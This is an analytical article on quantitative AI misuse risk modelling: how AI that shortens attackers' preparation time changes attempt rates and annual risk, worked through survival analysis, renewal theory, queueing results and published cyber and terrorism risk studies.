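# AI assistance as shorter attack timelines and faster attempt rates

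## Attempts, hazard rates and annual risk

Risk models of AI misuse estimate how much harm people could do with AI systems and how much of that harm the AI adds. Analysts call the added part uplift, which is the increase in risk, or in one parameter of a risk model, that AI assistance causes relative to a baseline without it. The most familiar kind of uplift is a higher chance of success. AI may also save attackers time, so even those who get no better at attacking may be ready sooner and may then try again. Estimating how this affects risk requires some mathematics of waiting times, most of it borrowed from demography, queueing theory and counterterrorism research.

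Suppose researchers give AI to half the participants in a trial. Both groups succeed equally often, but the group with AI finishes in half the time. The trial alone doesn't show whether risk has risen, because annual risk also depends on how many attempts people make in a year, and the trial measured only one attempt per participant.

### Where time enters the risk equation

An attempt here means one full cycle of preparing and carrying out an attack, whether or not it succeeds. The usual way to get from attempts to yearly harm is a product of four factors:

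expected annual harm = number of attackers × attempts per attacker per year × per-attempt success probability × harm per successful attack

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett et al., 2025) builds its models on these four factors. It splits the frequency of attacks into two factors because AI could both draw in more attackers and make each attacker faster, and experts can estimate the two effects better separately. Speed belongs to the second factor. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks et al., 2025), a companion report that covers nine cyber scenarios, separates "volume uplift" (more attacks) from "efficacy uplift" (a higher chance that each attack works).

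The third factor, written p below, is the chance that an attempt causes the intended harm if the attacker completes it without being stopped. The trial found no change in p, but risk could still change a lot through the other factors.

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) combines the first two factors into a single annual volume of attempts, N, and defines the harm that AI adds as the product with AI minus the product without it. If p and the harm per success (h) stay fixed, the added harm is (N with AI − N without AI) × p × h, so an increase in volume alone can raise expected harm. In the paper's own cyber calculations, AI adds volume on every pathway and also raises the success probability on some.

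Analyses differ on which risk factor a time saving affects. In *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026) use three factors for catastrophic terrorism: attempt rate, success rate and severity. They consider whether AI could compress the decades of training and funding relationships that armed proxy networks now need. They judge that this might raise all three factors, though it is the pathway they are least confident in. Analyses can differ because an attacker who saves six months can start the next attempt early, which raises the attempt rate, or spend the time rehearsing the current one, which raises the success rate. Assigning a time saving to one factor therefore requires an assumption about what attackers do with it.

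In a hypothetical case, ten attackers are active at any time, each attempt takes 12 months, and each completed attempt succeeds with probability 5%. For now, nobody intervenes. The attackers complete 10 attempts a year, so the expected number of successful attacks is 10 × 0.05 = 0.5 a year. Once police or defenders can stop an attempt midway, attack and arrest become competing risks, meaning the outcome depends on which happens first.

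### Hazard rates and survivor functions

Real attempts can take weeks or years rather than exactly 12 months, so a model needs a distribution of durations. Survival analysis offers two equivalent ways to describe one. Its vocabulary reflects the field's development through the study of deaths, but Rodríguez points out in *Survival Models* that the same tools work for age at marriage or time spent in a job.

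The survivor function, S(t), is the probability that the event has not happened by time t. For an attempt, it is the chance that the attacker is still preparing. The hazard rate is the chance per unit of time that the event happens now, given that it has not happened yet. It is a rate, not a probability, so it can exceed 1. A hazard of 2 per year means that the event tends to happen within months.

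To see how the two connect, take a constant hazard of 1 per year. On any given day an unfinished attempt has roughly a 1 in 365 chance of being completed, and a 364 in 365 chance of continuing. The chance that it continues through all 365 days is 364/365 multiplied by itself 365 times, which comes to about 0.37. With ever shorter steps than a day the product settles at exp(−1), also about 0.37. For any constant hazard λ (lambda) the same reasoning yields

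S(t) = exp(−λt)

and if the hazard varies, the sum of all the hazard accumulated up to time t takes the place of λt. Durations with a constant hazard follow the exponential distribution, whose mean is 1/λ. An average preparation time of 12 months corresponds to a hazard of 1 per year, and an average of six months to a hazard of 2.

The exponential distribution is memoryless, which means that the time already waited doesn't affect the expected remaining wait. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Poisson Processes* illustrates this with a bus. If the waiting time is exponential, a passenger who has waited 15 minutes can expect to wait as much longer as one who has just arrived. If the bus comes regularly every 16 minutes, the first passenger will board within a minute. Preparing an attack is surely more like the second case, at least in part, since someone eleven months into a year's work has normally made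 some progress. Rodríguez himself says the exponential is probably too simple to be useful on its own.

The Erlang distribution modestly improves on the exponential. It describes the total length of several stages in a row, where each stage has an exponential duration with the same mean. If an attempt has two stages that average six months each, the mean is still 12 months, but very quick attempts become rare because both stages would have to go unusually fast. Only 1.2% of attempts finish within the first month, compared with 8% under the exponential. The hazard of completion now starts at zero, reaches 1 per year at six months and levels off towards 2 per year, because an attempt that has run longer is more likely to have finished its first stage.

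Some evidence suggests that this shape fits. Kaplan (2012), in *Estimating the Duration of Jihadi Terror Plots in the United States*, used indictments and other public records to bracket the start dates of 30 plots that ended between September 2001 and June 2011. A two-stage Erlang curve gave a mean duration of 270 days, against 268 for an estimate that assumed no particular shape, and put 95% of plots between 33 and 750 days. An exponential curve with the same mean would have one plot in forty ending within a week. However, Kaplan measured each plot only up to the attack or the arrest, whichever came first, and 28 of the 35 plots he initially identified ended in arrest, so the plotters would probably have needed longer if left alone.

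### From a rate to the chance of at least one attack

Durations describe a single attempt. For a population of attackers, the standard model is the Poisson process, in which events occur at random times and at a constant average rate, each independent of the ones before. The gaps between events follow an exponential distribution. The sum of independent Poisson processes is also a Poisson process, according to lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare, so an analyst can pool many unconnected attackers into one stream and add their rates.

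Suppose that completed attempts arrive as a Poisson process at 10 a year and that each succeeds with probability 5%, whatever happened to the others. The successes then form a Poisson process of their own, with a rate of r = 0.5 a year. The chance that a whole year passes without a success is the survivor function of the waiting time for the first one, evaluated at one year, or exp(−r). Hence

probability of at least one success in a year = 1 − exp(−r)

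which is 39% for r = 0.5. When r is small, exp(−r) is very nearly 1 − r, and the probability is very nearly r itself. The leading error is r²/2, which is negligible at r = 0.01 and anything but at r = 1.

| Expected successes per year (r) | Probability of at least one |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.0% |
| 0.05 | 4.9% |
| 0.1 | 9.5% |
| 0.5 | 39.3% |
| 1 | 63.2% |
| 2 | 86.5% |

"Annual risk" can mean the expected number of successful attacks in a year or the probability of at least one, and a speed-up affects the two differently. Doubling the expected number from 0.05 to 0.1 almost doubles the probability, but doubling it from 0.5 to 1 multiplies the probability by only 1.6, because some of the extra successes fall in years that already had one.

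The Poisson assumption makes little difference in the hypothetical case. If exactly ten attempts end each year, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or 40% instead of 39%. *Earthquake Rates and Probabilities in the United States*, an explainer on seismic hazard, gives an example where the assumption matters more. Under the Poisson model, a site that averages one sizeable earthquake a year has a 63% chance of at least one in a given year. If the site had exactly one every year, the average rate would be the same but the chance would be 100%.

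For terrorism in the United States, Kaplan defends the assumption on two grounds. Earlier counts of attacks over time look consistent with a Poisson process, and most of the jihadi plotters were disaffected individuals who acted independently. The second ground would not hold if one organisation were timing the attacks. It would also be weaker if a first success inspired imitators or prompted defenders to tighten security.

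### Attempts in progress

The last tool links the number of attempts under way to how long they take. Little's law, a theorem from queueing theory, has this form:

average number in progress = starting rate × mean duration

*Little's Law as Viewed on Its 50th Anniversary* (Little, 2011) gives a short proof of the law. Over a period that begins and ends with nothing in progress, the total time that all items spend in the system, divided by the length of the period, is the average number in progress. The same total divided by the number of items is the mean duration. Dividing the first result by the second gives the number of items divided by the length of the period, which is the starting rate. The proof does not need a steady starting rate or an exponential distribution, and the order in which items finish makes no difference. Little adds that the result is exact for a record of past events.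 A forecast still needs assumptions about what comes next.

Analysts have used the law to estimate how many terrorist plots are in progress, which they cannot observe directly. *Terror Queues* (Kaplan, 2010), a model of undercover counterterrorism, assumes that plots begin at a rate of 100 a year and take a year on average, so without any intelligence agents 100 would be in progress at a typical moment. Kaplan's later study used data on American plots. There were 30 plots in 9.8 years, or 3.06 a year, and they lasted an average of 270 days, or 0.74 years, which gives an average of 2.26 plots in progress. Adjusting for the five plots whose start dates he could not establish raised the figure to 2.64. Kaplan also counted active plots month by month from the estimated start dates, and for the first eight years the count fluctuated around 2.26, as expected.

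In the hypothetical case, the law gives 10 = 10 × 1, where ten attempts are in progress, ten start each year, and each lasts one year. If AI halves the duration, the equation still holds if the number in progress falls to 5, the starting rate rises to 20 a year, or both change by smaller amounts. The equation alone doesn't determine which happens, because that depends on where attackers come from and what they do after an attempt.

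With a fixed inflow, the same number of attackers start each year and each makes one attempt. If AI assistance shortens those attempts, ten starts a year still lead to ten completed attempts a year, and the only lasting change is that fewer are in progress at once.

With a constant pool, the number of active attackers stays the same because attackers try again or others replace them. If AI assistance cuts the time per attempt from a year to six months, ten attackers complete twenty attempts a year instead of ten. The expected number of successes per year also doubles if p, the probability that an attempt succeeds, is unchanged.

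So the trial's result is compatible with both no change in annual risk and a doubling of it, even when nobody is trying to stop the attackers. Computer scientists face the same two possibilities when they test servers. Schroeder, Wierman and Harchol-Balter (2006), in *Open Versus Closed*, distinguish open systems, where new jobs arrive regardless of how fast old ones finish, from closed systems, where a new job starts only after another finishes. They complain that system designers generally pay little attention to which of the two they are using.

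Successful attacks can become more frequent without any change in the average number of exposed vulnerabilities. *A Queueing-Theoretic Framework for Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026) models AI as a multiplier on the rates at which attackers and defenders work. In one example, every rate quadruples. The average number of exposed vulnerabilities stays the same because flaws appear and disappear faster by the same factor, but successful exploits rise from 2.06 to 8.24 per unit of time.

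Which description fits real attackers depends partly on the kind of attack, since a suicide bomber makes one attempt while a ransomware group goes on to the next victim. Even for cyberattacks, where there are many incidents to study, it is unclear how much of the time saved goes into extra attempts. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), AI is contributing to faster and larger-scale attacks, but its exact effect on their frequency remains unknown, partly because better detection could also explain a rise in recorded attacks.

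## How a speed-up enters a time-to-event model

Preparation times vary, so a model has to represent the time attackers save as a change in the survivor function S(t), the chance that an attacker is still preparing at time t. Statisticians have two standard ways to make this change, and "twice as fast" means something different in each. Neither works well for an attack in which AI speeds up only some stages.

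### A faster clock or a higher hazard

In the accelerated failure time form, AI speeds up the attacker's clock (the "failure" here is the completion of an attempt). Everything happens c times as fast, where c is the compression factor, or baseline preparation time divided by preparation time with AI. After t months an attacker with AI is as far along as one without it would be after ct months, so

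S_AI(t) = S(ct)

If c is 2, an attacker with AI is as likely to be unfinished at six months as an attacker without AI is at twelve. The mean and median durations halve, as does the time by which the fastest tenth of attackers have finished.

In the proportional hazards form, AI multiplies the hazard of completion by a constant k at every moment:

h_AI(t) = k × h(t)

As Rodríguez shows, the survivor function is exp(−H), where H is the hazard accumulated up to time t. Multiplying the hazard by k also multiplies H by k, which gives

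S_AI(t) = S(t)^k

If k is 2, the chance of being unfinished at any given time is the square of what it was, so a 50% chance becomes 25%.

For exponential durations, the two forms are the same when k equals c. Both change S(t) from exp(−λt) to exp(−cλt). The hazard is constant over time, so speeding up the clock by some factor has the same effect as raising the hazard by that factor. In either case, a factor of 2 cuts the mean from 12 months to six.

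The forms separate once an attempt has stages. For the two-stage attempt described earlier, with an average of six months per stage, the share of attempts finished by a given time is:

| Time since the start | Without AI | Clock twice as fast | Hazard twice as high |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.2% | 4.5% | 2.5% |
| 3 months | 9.0% | 26.4% | 17.2% |
| 6 months | 26.4% | 59.4% | 45.9% |
| 12 months | 59.4% | 90.8% | 83.5% |
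| Mean duration | 12 months | 6 months | 7.5 months |

Running the clock twice as fast doubles the rate of both stages, so the hazard of completion starts at four times the baseline and falls towards twice the baseline as attackers finish their first stage. Doubling the hazard throughout therefore has a weaker effect than doubling the clock speed. Tripling the hazard throughout brings the mean down to 5.8 months, about the same as doubling the clock speed.

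The two models differ most when durations don't vary, as in the hypothetical case, where every attempt takes exactly 12 months. The hazard of completion is then zero until month 12, so doubling it has no effect, and AI would make no difference under proportional hazards. With the faster clock, the same attempt would take six months. The faster clock is surely the better description of time savings on work that has to get done. Proportional hazards make more sense for an attacker waiting for an opportunity that could turn up on any day, if AI raises the chance each day.

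Anyone who takes numbers from a study needs to know whether it estimated k or c. Medical trials often report hazard ratios, which are estimates of k. *Parametric Survival Models* (Rocke, 2021) states that this kind of clock model has proportional hazards only with the exponential and Weibull distributions. Even with a Weibull distribution, whose hazard rises or falls as a power of elapsed time, k and c can differ. If the hazard grows in proportion to elapsed time, a clock twice as fast quadruples it. Someone who read the resulting hazard ratio of 4 as a compression factor would expect a 12-month attempt to take three months, when it would take six.

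The clock form also covers attackers who get access to AI partway through. Someone six months into a 12-month attempt has six months of work left, which takes three months if c is 2. The whole attempt lasts nine months, so its overall compression is only 1.33. A much better model will therefore shorten attempts already under way by less than it shortens new ones.

### Stages that AI cannot shorten

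So far a single number has described the whole attempt. In the hypothetical case, nine of the 12 months are planning, learning and software work that AI can shorten. The other three depend on things it can't hurry, such as waiting for other people. If AI speeds up the nine months by a factor s, preparation time in months is

T = 9/s + 3

With s = 3, the nine months become three and the attempt takes six months, so c = 2. With s = 10, the attempt takes 3.9 months. Even if the nine months fell to zero, the other three would remain, so c cannot exceed 4.

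More generally, if AI can shorten a share f of the baseline time, then

c = 1 / (1 − f + f/s)

and the limit is 1/(1 − f). Computer engineers know this as Amdahl's law, which they use to work out how much faster a program runs when only part of it can use extra processors.

Entering s, measured on a software task, as c in a risk model overstates the rate of attempts. With s = 3, the model would have each attempt take four months and a constant pool of ten attackers complete 30 a year, when the true figure is 20. The error grows as AI improves. With s = 10, the model would give 100 attempts a year instead of about 31.

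The compression factor also depends on who is attacking. Suppose an experienced group can skip most of the learning and needs only three months of work that AI can shorten, plus the three months that it can't. A threefold speed-up takes this group from six months to four, so c is 1.5. The same threefold speed-up takes a novice who needs 15 months of work that AI can shorten from 18 months to eight, so c is 2.25. The novice gains more but is still slower than the experienced group.

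The limit of 4 isn't permanent either, because it rests on a judgement about what AI can't shorten, and such judgements date quickly. If AI could help with just one of the three remaining months, the threefold speed-up would give 5.3 months instead of six, but the limit on c would rise from 4 to 6. Estimates of AI's long-run effect are therefore very sensitive to whether AI can shorten small stages that look fixed today.

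Giving each stage its own clock avoids the errors of a single faster clock, which can match the average time but get the distribution around it wrong. Suppose the nine months and the three months are both averages of exponential stages, and AI cuts the nine to three. The mean falls from 12 months to six, as it would if a single clock ran twice as fast. However, 4.5% of attempts now finish within a month, compared with 5.6% under the single faster clock. This difference is small, but it would be much larger if the three months were a fixed minimum. No attempt could then finish within three months, but a single faster clock would wrongly shorten the minimum too, and 28% of attempts would finish by that time.

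Experiments from the 1990s suggest that real intrusions have distinct phases. In *A quantitative model of the security intrusion process based on attacker behavior*, Jonsson and Olovsson (1997) used data from intrusion experiments to identify a learning phase, a standard attack phase and an innovative attack phase. They expected success to be likely only in the standard phase. The times between breaches in that phase followed an exponential distribution, so engineers' methods for modelling equipment failures might also apply to security. The exponential distribution also means that one multiplier is enough for the standard phase, because the two forms of uplift are equivalent there. The learning phase needs a separate multiplier, because AI that only helped people learn would bring the first breach forward without changing the time between later breaches.

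### Parallel work and repeated steps

Adding up the stages assumes that each one starts when the last one ends. If the attackers could get through the three fixed months while doing the other nine months of work, the attempt would take nine months without AI, the length of the longer branch. A threefold speed-up would cut that branch to three months, so the whole attempt would take three months and c would be 3. Any further speed-up would not shorten the attempt unless AI also shortened the fixed three months.

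Speeding up one branch helps even less when durations are random. Suppose two branches run in parallel, each exponential with a mean of six months, and the attacker needs both. The slower of the two takes nine months on average. If AI halves the mean of one branch, the average falls only to seven months, because the other branch often finishes last. If AI eliminates one branch, and with it half the work, the average is still six months, so c is only 1.5.

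When the attacker needs only one of several routes to work, the hazards add up. Two independent routes, each with a hazard of 1 per year, have a combined hazard of 2 per year, so the average time until one works is six months. If AI triples the hazard on one route, the combined hazard rises to 4 per year and the average time falls to three months. The route that AI can't speed up doesn't hold the attacker back, since the other route is enough.

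Many steps also fail and have to be repeated. If each try takes time d and works with probability q, independently of earlier tries, the step takes d/q on average. A one-month step that works a third of the time takes three months on average. AI could cut this to a month and a half by halving the length of each try or by doubling the chance that it works. A higher q on one step can therefore shorten the whole attempt without changing the per-attempt success probability p. This assumes that a failed try only uses up time. If it also alerts the defenders or uses up the attacker's only opportunity, a higher q also affects whether the attempt is completed.

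### Time-to-compromise models

A 2005 model of intrusions already included several of these features. In *Time-to-Compromise Model for Cyber Risk Reduction Estimation*, McQueen, Boyer and colleagues estimated how much a set of security improvements had helped a small industrial control system. To do this, they estimated the time an attacker would need to gain a given level of access to one component, depending on the attacker's skill and the number of known flaws.

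The model has three processes. An attacker who already has a working exploit for one of the flaws needs a day on average. An attacker who knows of a flaw but has no exploit must find or write one, which takes 5.8 days per try, and moves on to another flaw if the try fails. New flaws become known at a constant rate of roughly one a month, and an attacker who has run out of options can wait for one. In reality, this third process runs in parallel with the other two, but McQueen and colleagues simplify by counting it only when the others have failed or don't apply.

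The model gives each process its own distribution. The wait for new flaws is exponential, so both forms of uplift have the same effect on it. The time for a single attempt at writing an exploit follows a gamma distribution with a shape parameter of 2 (a two-stage Erlang distribution), and the two forms affect it differently.

Much of the effect of skill comes from how many tries an attacker needs. McQueen and colleagues assume that an expert can exploit every known flaw and a beginner 30% of them. For a component with 20 known flaws, their formula implies that, without a ready exploit, an expert needs one try (5.8 days) and a beginner needs three on average (17.4 days). If AI gave the beginner an expert's success rate, this part of the attack would take a third as long, even though each try would still take 5.8 days.

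The case study also shows how much a compression factor can depend on the target. For the most exposed component, which had 19 known flaws, the model's estimate is 55.5 days for a novice and 2.9 for an expert. With no known flaws, the estimates are 193.4 and 21.0 days. So if AI raised a novice to expert level, c would be about 19 with the known flaws and about 9 without them. These ratios are only illustrations. McQueen and colleagues say they haven't validated the estimates, and the skill levels rest partly on one expert's assessment of 20 flaws. They chose the one-day average "somewhat arbitrarily"; one source suggested a few hours and another a few days.

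Alternative routes also limit how much a defence can slow an attacker. *Quantitative Cyber Risk Reduction Estimation Methodology for a Small SCADA Control System* (McQueen, Boyer and colleagues, 2006) finds such routes with a "compromise graph", whose nodes are the stages of a possible attack. The security improvements in the study removed 86% of the serious flaws that a scanner had found across the system. But the easiest way in went through a component that still had 11 of its 19 flaws, and an expert's time to compromise it rose only from 2.9 days to 3.8.

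*The β-Time-to-Compromise Metric for Practical Cyber Security Risk Estimation* addresses mathematical and methodological shortcomings in the original time-to-compromise metric. Rencelj Ling and Ekstedt adapt the metric to industrial control systems in *Estimating the Time-To-Compromise of Exploiting Industrial Control System Vulnerabilities*. *Intrusion process modeling for security quantification* treats an intrusion as a series of phases, each of which takes time and carries a chance that the system detects the attacker and cuts the intrusion short.

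Most large datasets cover victims rather than attackers' preparations. *Joint Hacking and Latent Hazard Rate Estimation* (Liu, Soska and colleagues, 2016) studied how long websites go before someone hacks them, using 49,347 entries from blacklists of compromised sites and 336,671 randomly sampled .com sites. Its model added together the hazards from each feature of a site and let each hazard change over time. It predicted held-out data much better than a standard proportional hazards model with constant effects. Attackers worked in campaigns, so the hazard for a given version of the WordPress publishing software could jump and then fall back to almost zero. If attackers take up AI in similar bursts, a constant k will describe its effect poorly.

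### Finding the stages that matter

To use a staged model, an analyst needs to know how much of an attack each stage takes up. Google DeepMind's *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025) is the most systematic attempt to work this out for AI and cyberattacks. It draws on over 12,000 attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, catalogued by Google's Threat Intelligence Group, and on other incident data. From these it selects seven typical attack chains, including phishing and denial of service, and divides each into phases from reconnaissance to the attacker's final objective. The records help to show where attackers have tried AI, but not whether it saved them time.

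Rodriguez and colleagues then looked for bottlenecks, which they define as phases that need at least 10% of the estimated resources for the whole attack. Ten experts estimated these resources using thirteen past cases. The measure converts the person-days a phase requires to dollars, at a salary of $500,000, and adds direct expenses. The framework's broader definition of cost also includes the knowledge a phase demands and how easily an attacker can repeat it against other targets.

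This is a sensible way to decide which AI capabilities to test, but shares of cost can't stand in for shares of calendar time. Six people working for one month use about as many person-days as one person working for six months, but only the second arrangement takes half a year. Waiting can also take months, yet it costs almost nothing. If the three fixed months in the hypothetical case are mostly waiting, their share of the cost could fall below the 10% threshold, and they would not count as a bottleneck. Yet those months set the limit on c, and they make up half of the attempt once AI has tripled the pace of everything else.

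A phase can pass the threshold and still matter little for speed. Even if a phase took exactly 10% of the calendar time and AI reduced it to nothing, the compression factor c would be only 1.11. Large compression factors require AI to shorten most of the long phases. Lower costs could still raise risk by making attacks affordable to more people, but that effect belongs in the number of attackers, not in the time each attempt takes.

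Rodriguez and colleagues conclude that the AI of early 2025 mainly increased attackers' speed and scale and did not give them breakthrough capabilities. If so, attack timelines are the right place to look for uplift. But their own test is only indirect evidence for this. An experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash solved 11 of 50 security challenges, with at most 30 commands for each. Their framework lists time to completion as something evaluators should measure, but the test produced a solve rate, which can't be converted into months saved without knowing how long people take to do the same work. The model is also far behind current ones, so its low score is weak evidence of which stages AI can shorten now.

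## More attempts per year at the same chance of success

Halving the length of an attempt can double the number of successful attacks per year, even if each attempt is no more likely to succeed. This argument comes from renewal theory, the branch of probability that studies events recurring after random intervals. The argument requires attackers to start again when they finish, and its simplest version also assumes that nobody tries to stop them.

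### One over the average cycle

Take an attacker who begins a new attempt as soon as the last one ends. The lengths of the attempts, T₁, T₂ and so on, are independent draws from one distribution with mean E[T]. The first n attempts take T₁ + T₂ + … + Tₙ, which is close to n × E[T] when n is large. A long period t therefore has room for about t/E[T] attempts, and with E[T] in years,

attempts per year = 1/E[T]

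Kaplan (2025) shows in *Notes on Renewal Processes* that this long-run rate depends only on the mean time per attempt. An attacker whose attempts always take six months averages two a year, and so does one whose attempts vary widely in length but average six months.

To get from attempts to successes, score each completed attempt 1 if it works and 0 if it doesn't. The average score is p, so

successes per year = p/E[T]

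Lecture notes from Aalto University prove the general version, known as the renewal-reward theorem. The long-run reward per unit of time is the average reward per cycle divided by the average cycle length. The reward may depend on the cycle's length, so the formula still works if longer attempts succeed more often, provided p is the average chance of success over all attempts.

In the hypothetical case, cutting the cycle from 12 months to six raises the expected number of successes from 0.5 a year to 10 × 0.05/0.5 = 1. The chance of at least one success in a year rises from 39% to 63%, and the average wait for the first success falls from about two years to one. Other compression factors work the same way:

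| Compression factor (c) | Attempts per year | Expected successes per year | Chance of at least one | p that would cancel the speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0.5 | 39% | – |
| 1.5 | 15 | 0.75 | 53% | 3.3% |
| 2 | 20 | 1 | 63% | 2.5% |
| 3 | 30 | 1.5 | 78% | 1.7% |

These probabilities use the Poisson formula, although no attacker needs to behave like a Poisson process. Kaplan shows that when many independent renewal processes are combined, the gaps between events approach an exponential distribution. Ten attackers aren't many, but p is small, so successes are a sparse and random selection of the attempts, which also improves the approximation.

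Averaging the lengths of the attempts under way on a particular day overestimates E[T], because longer attempts are more likely to be under way that day. If preparation times are exponential with a mean of 12 months, the attempts in such a sample will last 24 months on average. (Kaplan derives the same doubling for the gap between events during which an observer arrives.) An analyst who used 24 months as E[T] would predict five attempts a year from the ten attackers, when the true figure is ten.

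Averaging over different attackers causes an error in the same direction. If each attempt is equally likely to take three or nine months, the mean is six months and ten attackers complete about 20 attempts a year. If instead five attackers always take three months and five always take nine, the mean across attackers is still six months, but together they complete almost 27 attempts a year, 20 of them by the fast group. A trial that reports only the average time saved could therefore understate the number of extra attempts, especially if AI helps some people much more than others.

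The formula also gives a long-run rate, which a newly active attacker may take a while to reach. In one of Kaplan's examples, intervals are equally likely to have any length between zero and one unit of time. If the unit is a year, the mean interval is six months and the long-run rate is two a year, but the expected number in the first year is only 1.72.

### Do faster attacks only arrive earlier?

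One objection is that AI only brings forward attacks that would have happened anyway. This is correct in the long run if the number of attacks started each year is fixed, because ten starts a year lead to ten completed attempts a year, however long each attempt takes.

The change from 12 months to six still produces extra attempts for a while. Suppose attempts start at even intervals and AI doubles every attacker's speed on the same day, including those already partway through. On that day ten attempts are in progress, with between zero and 12 months of work left at the old speed. At the new speed, all ten finish within six months, instead of only five. Attackers who start after the change begin to finish just as this backlog runs out, and the rate returns to ten a year.

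| Completed attempts | Without AI | Fixed inflow | Constant pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Months 1–6 | 5 | 10 | 10 |
| Months 7–12 | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Months 13–18 | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Months 19–24 | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Total over two years | 20 | 25 | 40 |

The one-off excess is five attempts, equal to the drop in the number in progress from ten to five. In general, the excess equals the number of attempts started per year times the reduction in preparation time in years. Here, the five extra attempts add 0.25 expected successes. The chance of at least one success is 53% in the first year and returns to 39% in each year after that.

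If AI helps only with attempts that begin after it arrives, the excess is the same size but comes six months later. The slow attempts already under way continue to finish at their usual rate for a year, and from month seven the new, faster ones finish alongside them.

Each further improvement in AI would produce another, smaller surge. Halving the time from six months to three would add 2.5 attempts, and the next halving would add 1.25. The surges can never add more than ten attempts in total, because ten were in progress at the start and that number can't fall below zero. A constant pool of attackers has no such limit, because they complete more attempts every year for as long as the speed-up lasts.

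The two populations produce the same record for the first six months. An analyst who saw completed attempts double over that period couldn't tell whether the increase would last. Even accurate incident counts from just after a capable model's release are therefore poor evidence of a permanent rise in the attempt rate.

The surge matters most if defences are about to improve. Suppose a new defence will make every attempt fail from a known date. If that date is two years away, the surge raises the number of attempts completed in time from 20 to 25, and the chance of at least one success from 63% to 71%. If it is six months away, the number of attempts doubles from five to ten, and the chance rises from 22% to 39%. So even with a fixed inflow, bringing attacks forward can allow one to succeed that would otherwise have come too late. If conditions are not going to change, bringing the attacks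 forward by six months makes little difference to the total harm.

Even when attackers make several attempts each, working faster raises the attempt rate permanently only if they use the time they save for attempts they would not otherwise have made, or if others take their place sooner. If ten new attackers appear each year and each gives up after three attempts, 30 attempts finish each year in the long run, however fast the attackers work.

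### When twice the attempts doesn't mean twice the successes

AI might make attempts faster but less likely to succeed, for example if attackers skip checks they would once have done. In a constant pool of attackers who keep trying, each has p/E[T] expected successes per year, so shortening attempts by a factor of c makes no difference if p also falls to p/c. At c = 2, that means a drop from 5% to 2.5%. If p falls only to 4%, expected successes per year rise from 0.5 to 0.8 in the constant pool, but fall from 0.5 to 0.4 with a fixed inflow of people who try once, after the initial surge has passed. A trial that found AI users to be quicker but slightly less successful would therefore suggest more successes per year from persistent attackers and slightly fewer from people who try once.

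The expected number of successes doesn't depend on whether attempts are independent, but the chance of at least one success does. Suppose all ten attackers rely on the same method, which has a 5% chance of working, and every attempt succeeds if it works. Doubling the attempts from 10 to 20 doubles the expected number of successes from 0.5 to 1, but the chance of at least one stays at 5%, because the extra attempts also fail if the method doesn't work.

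Uncertainty about p has a milder version of the same effect. If p is equally likely to be 10% or zero, it still averages 5%, but halving the cycle raises the chance of at least one success in a year only from 32% to 43%, compared with 39% to 63% when p is known to be 5%. If an attack may not be feasible at all, speed is likely to add less to this probability than the standard formula implies.

Learning has the opposite effect. Suppose an attacker's chance of success starts at 5% and rises by one percentage point with every attempt. In five years, an attacker with a 12-month cycle makes five attempts, at 5% to 9%, and ten such attackers would average 3.5 successes in total. With a six-month cycle, each makes ten attempts, at 5% to 14%, and the average total is 9.5. Halving the cycle multiplies expected successes by 2.7, even though AI has not changed the chance of success on the first, fifth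 or any other attempt. How much attackers learn from failure will vary, since some failures reveal little about what went wrong.

Some attackers want only one successful attack. If each of the ten retires after a success and nobody replaces them, the number of attackers gradually falls. This hardly matters in the first year, when doubling the attempt rate raises the expected number of successes from 0.5 to 0.98 instead of 1. Over ten years, it raises the expected number from 4.0 to 6.4, well short of double. If the attackers could go on indefinitely, all ten would eventually succeed at either rate, and faster attempts would again only make the successes come earlier.

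Targets can run out too. If there are 100 suitable targets and attackers can try each only once, ten attackers will use them up in ten years with 12-month attempts and in five years with six-month attempts. The expected total is five successes either way. If 15 new targets appear each year, the long-run attempt rate can rise from 10 a year to 15, but not to 20.

Money, equipment and recruits can impose similar limits. An attacker who can afford only one attempt a year will still make one a year if AI cuts the work from 12 months to six, unless AI also makes the attempt cheaper. A pause between attempts also weakens the effect. If attackers wait three months after each attempt, the full cycle shortens from 15 months to nine, and the attempt rate rises by a factor of 1.67 instead of doubling. E[T] in the renewal formula must therefore include all the time from the end of one attempt to the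 end of the next.

### Attempt rates in SaferAI's cyber models

The most detailed published estimates of how AI changes attempt rates come from the cyber models that Murray and colleagues built at SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk management. The nine scenarios, published in December 2025, range from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the cyber unit of a leading state. Each multiplies the four factors of the risk equation, and the first two give

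volume uplift = (attackers × attempts per attacker, with AI) / (attackers × attempts per attacker, without AI)

In the hypothetical case with a constant pool of attackers, the volume uplift is (10 × 2)/(10 × 1) = 2. It would also be 2 if AI doubled the number of attackers but didn't change their speed, so the ratio alone can't show whether AI has saved anyone time.

The report's worked example is ransomware groups of about ten people who extort small and medium-sized firms. An attempt is an attack on one firm, so it takes days instead of months. Public records contain little about failed attempts, so the baseline rests partly on a calculation of how much work a group can do. Murray and colleagues assume that half of attempts fail after one person-day, a quarter fail after five, and the remaining quarter take ten and may succeed. The mean is 4.25 person-days, which they round up to five. A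 group with six members working full-time on attacks could then manage about six attempts a week. They halve this to get about 150 attempts a year, because six a week seemed too many for a small group to organise and members sometimes have to wait for one another.

Two other methods gave higher figures. Working back from recorded successes suggested about 350 attempts a year, and a group that needed roughly one ransom payment a month would have to make about 400. Murray and colleagues settled on 200 as the most likely value, with a range of 75 to 500.

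The workload calculation applies the renewal argument to working time instead of calendar time, and it shows why E[T] must include failed attempts. If AI halved the length of only the ten-day attempts, the mean would fall from 4.25 person-days to 3, and the group could make about 40% more attempts rather than twice as many. The halving for coordination might also remain, however fast the technical work became. However, a lack of money or victims did not seem to limit these groups. There are tens of millions of small and medium-sized firms worldwide, and many are slow to fix known flaws.

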